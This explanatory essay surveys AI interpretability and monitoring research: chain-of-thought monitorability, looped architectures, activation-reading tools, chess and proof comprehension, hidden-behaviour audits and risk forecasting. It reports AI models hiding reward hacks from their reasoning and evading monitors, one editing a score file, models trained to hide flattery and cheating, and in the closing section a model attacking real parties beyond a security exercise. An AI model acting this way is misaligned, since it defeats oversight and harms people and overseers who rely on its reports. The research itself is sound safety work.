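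Rewarding the written reasoning itself can make it less accurate. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon about reward hacks, in which a model gets a good score by cheating at the task. The share of hacks that the chain of thought failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that did not reward the reasoning, this share stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the reward caused the change. The experiment was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

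Training can also make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It helped with three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, and it also improved predictions of unsafe answers from models that had not had such training. Informativeness is a better target than a convincing story, but an informative chain of thought can still be unfaithful. For example, the schoolbook account of 36 + 59 is highly informative about the answer, 95, but describes a method the model didn't use.

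### Stronger models need to write less

OpenAI's November paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), uses two indirect measures of how much developers can learn from a model's chain of thought. One is how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The other is how well it can control the reasoning it does write, as in the March tests. A rise in either suggests that developers can learn less from the chain of thought, though OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

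The first measure rises when the base model, the model before it learns to reason at length, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and equals e^loss. A loss of 2.00 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, because the first stage of training optimises it. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve its reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

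The effect of reinforcement learning on control probably depends on what the training rewards. The November study reports that it *can* increase control, but in the March study, a small open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

The link with perplexity is more worrying, because nobody wants to give up better predictions. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the link is consistent, and asks all the leading companies to publish the figures for their own models, as OpenAI has done. But a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Measuring this ability therefore shows only how much a model could leave out of its text, and separate tests are needed to find out how much it does leave out.

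The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, has been following such tests. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Recurrent depth and OpenAI's Astra

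Recurrent depth is an architecture in which a model repeats internal computation without writing the intermediate steps as text. It became controversial in September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The news site The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that the model uses recurrent depth. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI uses it for part of the model.

In a model of this kind, also called a looped transformer, the activations go through some of the same layers more than once before the model outputs a token. A model with 60 layers that runs 30 of them twice performs as many successive steps as one with 90 layers but stores only 60 layers' worth of weights, which makes the design commercially attractive. Looping also lets the model do a longer calculation between one written token and the next.

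Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that safety researchers were alarmed because they had long feared a move from readable reasoning to "neuralese". Neuralese is reasoning in a form that people cannot reliably understand, and the fear was that companies would adopt it because it performs better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but replied that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023 that could do little in a single pass. TNW (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

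Doubling the depth has a limited effect on very long problems. The hypothetical model that could perform 100 steps in a pass would now perform 200, so a problem of 1,000 steps would require at least four written results instead of nine. But a problem of 150 steps would no longer require the one written result it needed before. Better training can also fit more useful work into the same number of steps, as the link with perplexity suggests, so a model no deeper than GPT-4 might still do far more without writing.

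OpenAI found in tests that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text, and other tests suggest that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. The company said it needs ways of examining models that do not depend on the chain of thought.

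It is not clear that recurrent depth is responsible. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) sees no evidence against the looped design, and thinks a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and has less need to go back over its work. This may well explain why the text is shorter, but it doesn't fully explain why the text contains less evidence of misbehaviour, since a short chain of thought could still mention a cheat. Settling the matter would require training otherwise identical models with and without the loops.

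The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, published its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) in January. The brief says that developers should count the harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of any architecture that reasons in an opaque way, at least until methods for examining a model's internals can provide similar insight.

### Turning activations into words

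Two methods from 2026 are meant to provide that insight by translating internal states into language. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May, work on the same principle as sparse autoencoders but use ordinary text in place of a list of features. One model receives a set of activations and describes them in words. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training favours descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which discourages the first model from leaving out anything important. Researchers can also compare the rebuilt activations with the originals to measure how much a description recovers, without knowing beforehand what the activations represent.

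A description can get a good reconstruction score even if some of its statements are false. The description of a loan decision might read, "a nurse with high debts, probably a refusal". If the second model relies mainly on "high debts", the score would barely drop even if the applicant were not a nurse. Researchers could delete "nurse" and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. To find out whether the debts affected the decision, they would have to change the activations and see whether the decision changed.

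The other method is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July. It starts from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. A slight change to the stream at one layer alters what the later layers compute, and so alters the words the model is likely to produce, both immediately and further on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens for layer ℓ as the average of these effects:

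J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and h(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction is how much a small change in the first changes the second, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 different texts. Multiplying a set of activations by J(ℓ), then converting the result into words as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model output at some point. The average is over many texts because a single text would mix up what the model *could* write about with what it is about to write in that text.

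The words the lens shows could be a by-product of a calculation that takes place elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments that test this. When Claude is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" while the model was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the right ones for China, so at least four different calculations used the same representation.

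The model's reports also follow these patterns. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This report was accurate about its state at the time, but not about its original choice.

The lens can also reveal things that a model's text leaves out. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. While it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". This is useful as a warning, but "manipulating data" can also mean something innocent. The experiments with spiders and countries are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the pattern and predicted the result.

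### What a model cannot put into words

Anthropic uses the name J-space for the set of patterns that the lens finds. At any moment the J-space contains no more than a few dozen concepts, which together make up under 10% of the model's internal activity. That share depends partly on how many words the researchers allow in the mixture that represents an activation. Without a limit, almost any activation could be written as a mixture of words, because the vocabulary contains more words than the residual stream has dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* allows only a small number of words in each mixture and describes the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary.

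To find out what the J-space does, the researchers deleted its most active contents at every point in a text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions, found facts in passages, and judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. But its success at multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero, and it became worse at summarising and writing rhymes than a much smaller model. Although the J-space is small, many more parts of the network read from and write to its patterns than is usual for other patterns, in some places about a hundred times as many.

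Anthropic compares this arrangement to the global workspace theory of the brain, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and people can report only what enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can access. The comparison is incomplete because the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth, whereas the model broadcasts its patterns within a single pass and has no obviously separate specialised processes.

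The theory suggests why a model might give a false account of its own arithmetic. If the rough estimate and the last digit never enter the part of the model it can report from, it has to explain its method from general knowledge about addition. This is a guess, though, and the lens picks up intermediate results in other calculations, such as "nine" and then "seven" when Claude silently works out 3² − 2.

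An experiment with a Spanish passage produced something close to the split-brain patient's condition in Claude. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in its language. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude did so in fluent Spanish. The part of the network that wrote the continuation did not use the representation that Claude used to answer questions about the language.

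Tasks that a model can still do after its J-space is deleted pose a problem for explaining decisions. One such task is classifying a text as positive or negative, and judging whether a loan application is a good risk is also a classification. If a language model has classified enough applications to do it automatically, it might refuse one without the reason ever entering the J-space. If the applicant asked why, the model could give a fluent answer that wasn't based on the actual reason. A bank could reduce this risk by making the model work through each case in writing, but only if the case is hard enough for the model to need the writing.

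Most of the processing lies outside the J-space, but that does not make it unexplainable. People cannot report how they keep their balance, yet physiologists have learned a good deal about it. Much of what a language model does automatically is grammar, and Arora and colleagues traced a grammatical rule to about 100 neurons without relying on the model's own reports.

Neither of the two new methods can easily find a concept that people have no words for. A natural language autoencoder has to describe everything in ordinary language, and the Jacobian lens, in its basic form, can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. For the imagined entropy detector, the lens might show "heat" in one text and "mixture" in another, but those words would not help a reader see the connection without the concept of entropy.

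## Whether people can understand what more capable systems know

People may still be able to learn a concept that has no name, but Yampolskiy's claim of incomprehensibility is true only if there is something that no human could ever fully understand. Chess is a good first test of that claim because computers have played better than any human for about two decades, and they play perfectly in positions with few pieces.

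### Wins that nobody can follow

A chess endgame table lists every possible position with a given number of pieces, along with who wins and how many moves it takes if both sides play perfectly. To make one, a computer starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks the positions in which White can give mate at once, then those in which every Black move leads to one of these, and so on. It then does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws.

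Complete chess endgame tables now exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, or about 424 trillion positions. The longest win takes 549 moves, whereas a whole game between people usually lasts about 40. The eight-piece tables are unfinished, but in 2021 a partial search found a position in which the winner needs 584 moves just to reach a decisive capture or promotion. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier record, a win in 262 moves, and found it eerie. He thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner.

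The table's answers are correct, and a person can check any one of them against its neighbours. If an entry gives mate in 549, White must have a move after which Black can hold out for 548 more moves but no longer. Looking up Black's replies takes a few minutes. Checking every position at one per second would take about 13 million years, so people use a program for that. But even checking every entry would not show a player what White is trying to do for the first 400 moves.

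On one view, White wins only because of how an enormous number of variations turn out, and no simpler idea, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, sums them up. The win would then be a brute fact, like the colour of the billionth cell in rule 30. This may be true of many long wins, though nobody has proved that they have no shorter explanation.

People have learned from the tables in easier cases. In 1977, the American grandmaster Walter Browne played with a queen against a computer that had a rook and used an early table to defend. The queen can always win the rook or give mate within 31 moves, but Browne failed in 50. After studying the endgame, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. The English grandmaster John Nunn later wrote three books of endgame advice based on such tables.

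Even the moves in the 549-move win can be explained in the sense used here. A program playing it chooses each move because the table lists that move as the fastest way to win. That explanation is short and completely faithful, although nobody can briefly explain why the move is good.

The tables also come from exhaustive search, which takes computing power rather than intelligence. Going from six pieces to seven multiplied the number of positions by 112, and going to eight multiplies it by another 90. A system that acts in the wider world cannot list every situation in advance, so it has to rely on regularities, which people might be able to learn.

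### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many familiar human concepts in the network, although its training included no human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

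They represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each neuron in a layer. Multiplying each weight by that neuron's activation and adding up the results gives the concept's score in a position. AlphaZero's search prefers some lines of play to others, so the researchers looked for the simplest v that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step:

minimise Σ |vᵢ| such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for all t ≤ T

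Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and a rejected one, and T is the number of moves compared. In practice the inequality needs a margin, since v = 0 would otherwise satisfy it. For some concepts the inequality is reversed, because the preferred line avoids something. The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Concepts that separate two such strong versions are likely to be advanced.

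This produced many candidates, some familiar and some useful in only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared the network's activations in AlphaZero's games with those in grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than patterns from the grandmasters' games. That removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would remain.

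Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, name the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published scores do not identify the players:

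| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues calculate that the average gain is statistically significant. A cruder test that ignores the size of the gains is less decisive. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about 5% of the time.

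In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king. In one variation, this lets White give up the queen a few moves later and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four new ones. AlphaZero's idea can be explained in a few sentences, unlike the 549-move win.

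The study had no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have partly encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, and that the puzzles varied in difficulty. A player can also find the right move without understanding everything behind it. One player chose AlphaZero's pawn move but missed a subtle queen move in the plan that followed.

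How the researchers selected the concepts matters more for Yampolskiy's claim. They kept only concepts they could teach to another program, so their results are evidence that people can learn *some* of what AlphaZero knows, but don't establish how much. Incomprehensibility requires only that people be unable to understand some of it.

### Learning physics from a network

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI methods for physics, predicts in the excerpt that computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first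 principles. But he thinks new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the chess study, now focuses her interpretability research on teaching people at least some of what networks know. She draws on an idea from educational theory, the "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The zone moves as the learner improves, so a concept out of reach today may be within reach after a few intermediate steps. A concept would be permanently incomprehensible only if no series of such steps led to it.

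Hall and Vold, in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, likewise want people to treat AI as a teacher and study how it won at Go. Chess and Go players can learn from examples and test themselves by playing, but Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they could not fully explain to their colleagues. Even a correct hunch would not give a physicist the explanation she was looking for, though a grandmaster can win a game with one.

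### Proofs that computers checked first

Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof that a decision was correct, so the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 test his claim fairly directly. Each proof is an accurate explanation that anyone can read, and the remaining question is whether people can understand it.

Some of the results are easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, is about polynomial formulas that move every point of a space to some point of the same space. It implies that if the formulas change the volume of every tiny region by the same nonzero factor, no two points can end up in the same place. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample, which 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, prints in full. With u written for 1 + xy, its three formulas are:

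P = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

These formulas double every small volume and turn it into its mirror image. But they move both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), as anyone can confirm with school arithmetic.

The arithmetic proves that the conjecture is false without giving much idea why. Another change of notation helps. When R is not zero, let w = uR/x. The three formulas then combine into a single equation:

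w³ − 2w² + QRw − 2PR² = 0

Someone who knows where a point ended up knows P, Q and R, and can solve this equation for w and work back to where the point started. But a cubic equation usually has three different solutions, counting complex numbers, and each one leads to a different starting point, so these formulas typically move three points to the same place. This explains why the counterexample works, but not how Claude found it.

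Longer proofs take more work. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts describes a question about how many edges you must follow to get from one corner to another of a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. On a cube, three edges are always enough. Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions (for the cube, 6 − 3 = 3). In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more. Researchers then disagreed about whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, is always enough.

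In November, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in a 57-page paper. Six days later, a computer had checked the proof but no person had, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. Specialists can read 57 pages, so length alone will not keep them from understanding the proof.

Mathematicians responded less warmly to another result. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI had put thousands of agents to work on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Less than two weeks later, mathematicians were saying that the solution did not tell them much, according to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026). This is weak evidence of a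 permanent limit on what people can understand, because they often need much longer than two weeks to absorb a colleague's difficult proof.

The number of results also makes them hard to understand. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Only ten included even a summary of the model's attempts. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to understand that statement well enough to see that it matches the original problem. If each paper took an expert a month to understand, one expert would need 31 years to get through them all, while 372 experts could do it in a month.

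In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in these papers could use them for many other things. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI both understand and apply the ideas. His expectation of further uses seems reasonable, though the proofs are too recent for anyone to have tested it.

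### Proofs too long to survey

Philosophers have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their strategy is easy to follow. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in that smallest map. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that a map containing it could be shrunk, coloured with four colours, and restored to its original size with the colouring extended to fit. The smallest map would therefore need only four colours, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

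In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody can *survey* the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read it through and verify every step. He imagined Martian mathematicians who come to trust a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes proofs that the others can follow. Later he only assures them that he has checked a result himself, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was similar, except that people have independent evidence of how computers work. He concluded that accepting the theorem made mathematics partly an experimental science.

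Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is a way to find out whether it is correct, and has no bearing on whether it is a proof. People can check proofs in other ways, including by computer. This is a good answer to doubts about whether a proof is correct, and proof checkers have strengthened it, as when Georges Gonthier finished a fully computer-checked version of the four-colour proof in 2005. But Teller's reply does not help someone who wants to understand why four colours are enough.

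In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues simplified the proof and cut the list to 633 arrangements. Nobody can keep 633 cases in mind either, but a reader can understand the strategy completely and leave the routine checking to a machine. The proof still doesn't give a single reason that covers all the cases, and there may not be one.

Communities can also understand more than any one of their members. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, and it runs to more than 10,000 pages. Hardly anyone has mastered the whole proof, but specialists can explain each part. Mathematicians have collaborated more directly in "polymath" projects, in which many people work on a problem together online. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls 16 of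 these projects between 2009 and 2021, including one that worked on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without settling it.

This sharing of work depends on how the parts of a proof fit together. A mathematician can use a colleague's theorem without knowing its proof because the theorem itself is short. A group can therefore understand more than one unaided person can, but only if the explanation divides into parts with short connections between them. Successes in chess and mathematics are encouraging, but they do not guarantee that a superintelligence's decisions would have such explanations.

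An AI tutor could look for good ways to divide up an explanation and for notation that shortens it. Its students would need a way to tell a helpful simplification from a persuasive mistake. In mathematics, they can ask it to prove each intermediate claim and have a computer check the proof. In chess, they can try the idea on the board. There may be no comparable test for other subjects, such as how to run an economy. Students who accepted the tutor's account there would be closer to Tymoczko's Martians, who accept a brilliant mathematician's results on his word.

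## Whether explaining a system makes it predictable or controllable

Explaining an AI system might be the best way to predict and control it, although explanation isn't always necessary for successful use. Doctors used aspirin successfully long before anyone could explain how it worked. An engineer who knows why a neural network rejects loan applicants is more likely to guess how it will treat an unusual applicant and to find the right thing to change. To test how much this kind of knowledge helps, researchers have planted behaviours in models and asked others to find them.

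### Searching for planted behaviours

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model that had learned to cheat for good scores and hide it. Three of the teams found the hidden objective, but not all four could examine the model's internals. With so few teams, it is hard to separate the value of access to the internals from skill or luck, and people who already know the answer can't repeat the search.

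Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They trained versions of a Meta language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was flattering every user, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. They combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which made 56 versions. The agent questioned a version, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It tried each version 16 times with each set of tools.

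With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools used another AI system to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the versions. But on versions given the more effective training against confession, these tools lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points.

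More information can make an investigator less successful by suggesting false leads. One tool strengthened an internal pattern associated with honesty, the kind of intervention Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The models then often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigating agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Strengthening the pattern changed the models' behaviour without making them more honest.

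In some cases, looking inside the model clearly helped. Through conversation, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for regulation and criticism of governments, asked about those subjects, and found the bias in eight attempts. With two of the tools that only wrote prompts, it succeeded 15 times each. Another version of the model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

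These results could overstate or understate how useful interpretability is. Narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually, so real problems could be harder to detect. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence.

How easily a hidden behaviour can be detected also depends on what the behaviour is. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify them. A deliberately poor answer can look just like an honest failure, whereas flattery is visible in ordinary conversation.

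### Features against simple probes

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use a *linear probe*, which is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two tools recognise users who intend harm. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to ignore accidental patterns in its training examples and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some test prompts disguised harmful requests and others were harmless but looked harmful, in ways not found in the training prompts.

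The ordinary probe, which could use every activation, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to one autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. A probe with about 20 features handled new prompts of the familiar kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the autoencoder had apparently lost information that mattered for the task.

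The successful probe uses the network's internals but explains almost nothing. It computes a score from a long list of weights, and reading the list would not tell a person what the network had recognised. Access to the internals was very useful for this task, but splitting them into readable features made the result worse.

The features did help the researchers understand their data. They showed that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned to detect these differences instead of harm. Smith and colleagues removed the differences before the comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the autoencoder. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods can find such flaws about as well. It also reports that combining autoencoders with simpler methods did not consistently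 beat the simpler methods alone.

A newer experiment suggests one reason for these disappointments. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. Three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the features that produced it. For instance, it could record the sum and the difference of an applicant's income and debts. A researcher could work out both original figures from these two numbers but would find no feature that stood for debt alone.

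Goodfire's neuron descriptions may also fail on unfamiliar text, as testingthewaters warned in a November 2026 post. By the standard proposed there, people should learn more about what a model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests trying the descriptions on several kinds of text, including malicious prompts, nonsense, and invented patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. These tests have only been proposed, and the descriptions might pass them. They are worth running because the probes that used 20 features looked sound until the researchers changed the kind of prompt.

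### Forecasting behaviour from statistics

Developers can make some predictions about a model without looking inside it. They routinely forecast a large model's loss by training small ones and extending the curve. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50, a second trained with ten times the computing power has 2.30, and a third with a hundred times has 2.14. These figures fit a fixed loss of 1.5 plus a remainder that shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase. A model with a thousand times the computing power should therefore have a loss of about 2.01. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so developers cannot tell from the forecast which problems the new model will solve or how it will treat its users.

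Rare behaviour is harder to forecast because a developer may never see it in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got around this by estimating how *likely* each query is to produce the behaviour, which can be above zero even if the model behaves well every time anyone looks. They found that the probability for the riskiest query often grows in a regular way as the number of queries n increases:

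−log p(n) = K / nᶜ

Here p(n) is the probability for the riskiest of n queries. The researchers estimate the constants K and c from the ten riskiest queries in a small sample.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 queries produces it once in 1,000 tries. Using base-10 logarithms, the left side of the equation falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 49 tries, although a developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

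Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than not knowing whether a failure will occur once a year or once an hour.

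The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sample. Real users change their approach when one fails, and they find new uses for a model. The researchers did not study such changes, nor could they check forecasts for the billions of queries a popular model receives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecast the risk from unexamined queries, using 30% of a pool of 7,725 queries to make the forecasts and the rest to check them. This is a fair test of the statistics, but the unseen queries were of the same kind as the others.

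In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. They rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, which measure demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that requires level 4 reasoning.

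One way to measure the accuracy of such predictions is to pick at random a question that the model got right and another that it got wrong, and check whether the first had the higher predicted chance of success. Random guessing would rank the two correctly half the time. The method of Zhou and colleagues did so 84% of the time for familiar kinds of task, 81% for new tasks, and 75% for entirely new collections of questions. The drop from 81% to 75% mainly affected models that reason at length, including the strongest in the study. The researchers think their data included too few combinations of demands and too few very hard questions. If so, more data would help, but the questions would have to get harder as models improve.

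These ability profiles explain a failure in the way a teacher might explain a pupil's wrong answer by saying that the pupil cannot yet do fractions. Such an explanation is enough to predict failure on other questions about fractions, but it does not describe the process that led to the wrong answer. It also concerns what a model *can* do, whereas many safety questions are about what a capable model *will* do.

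### When a model suspects a test

Forecasts based on testing also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

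In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

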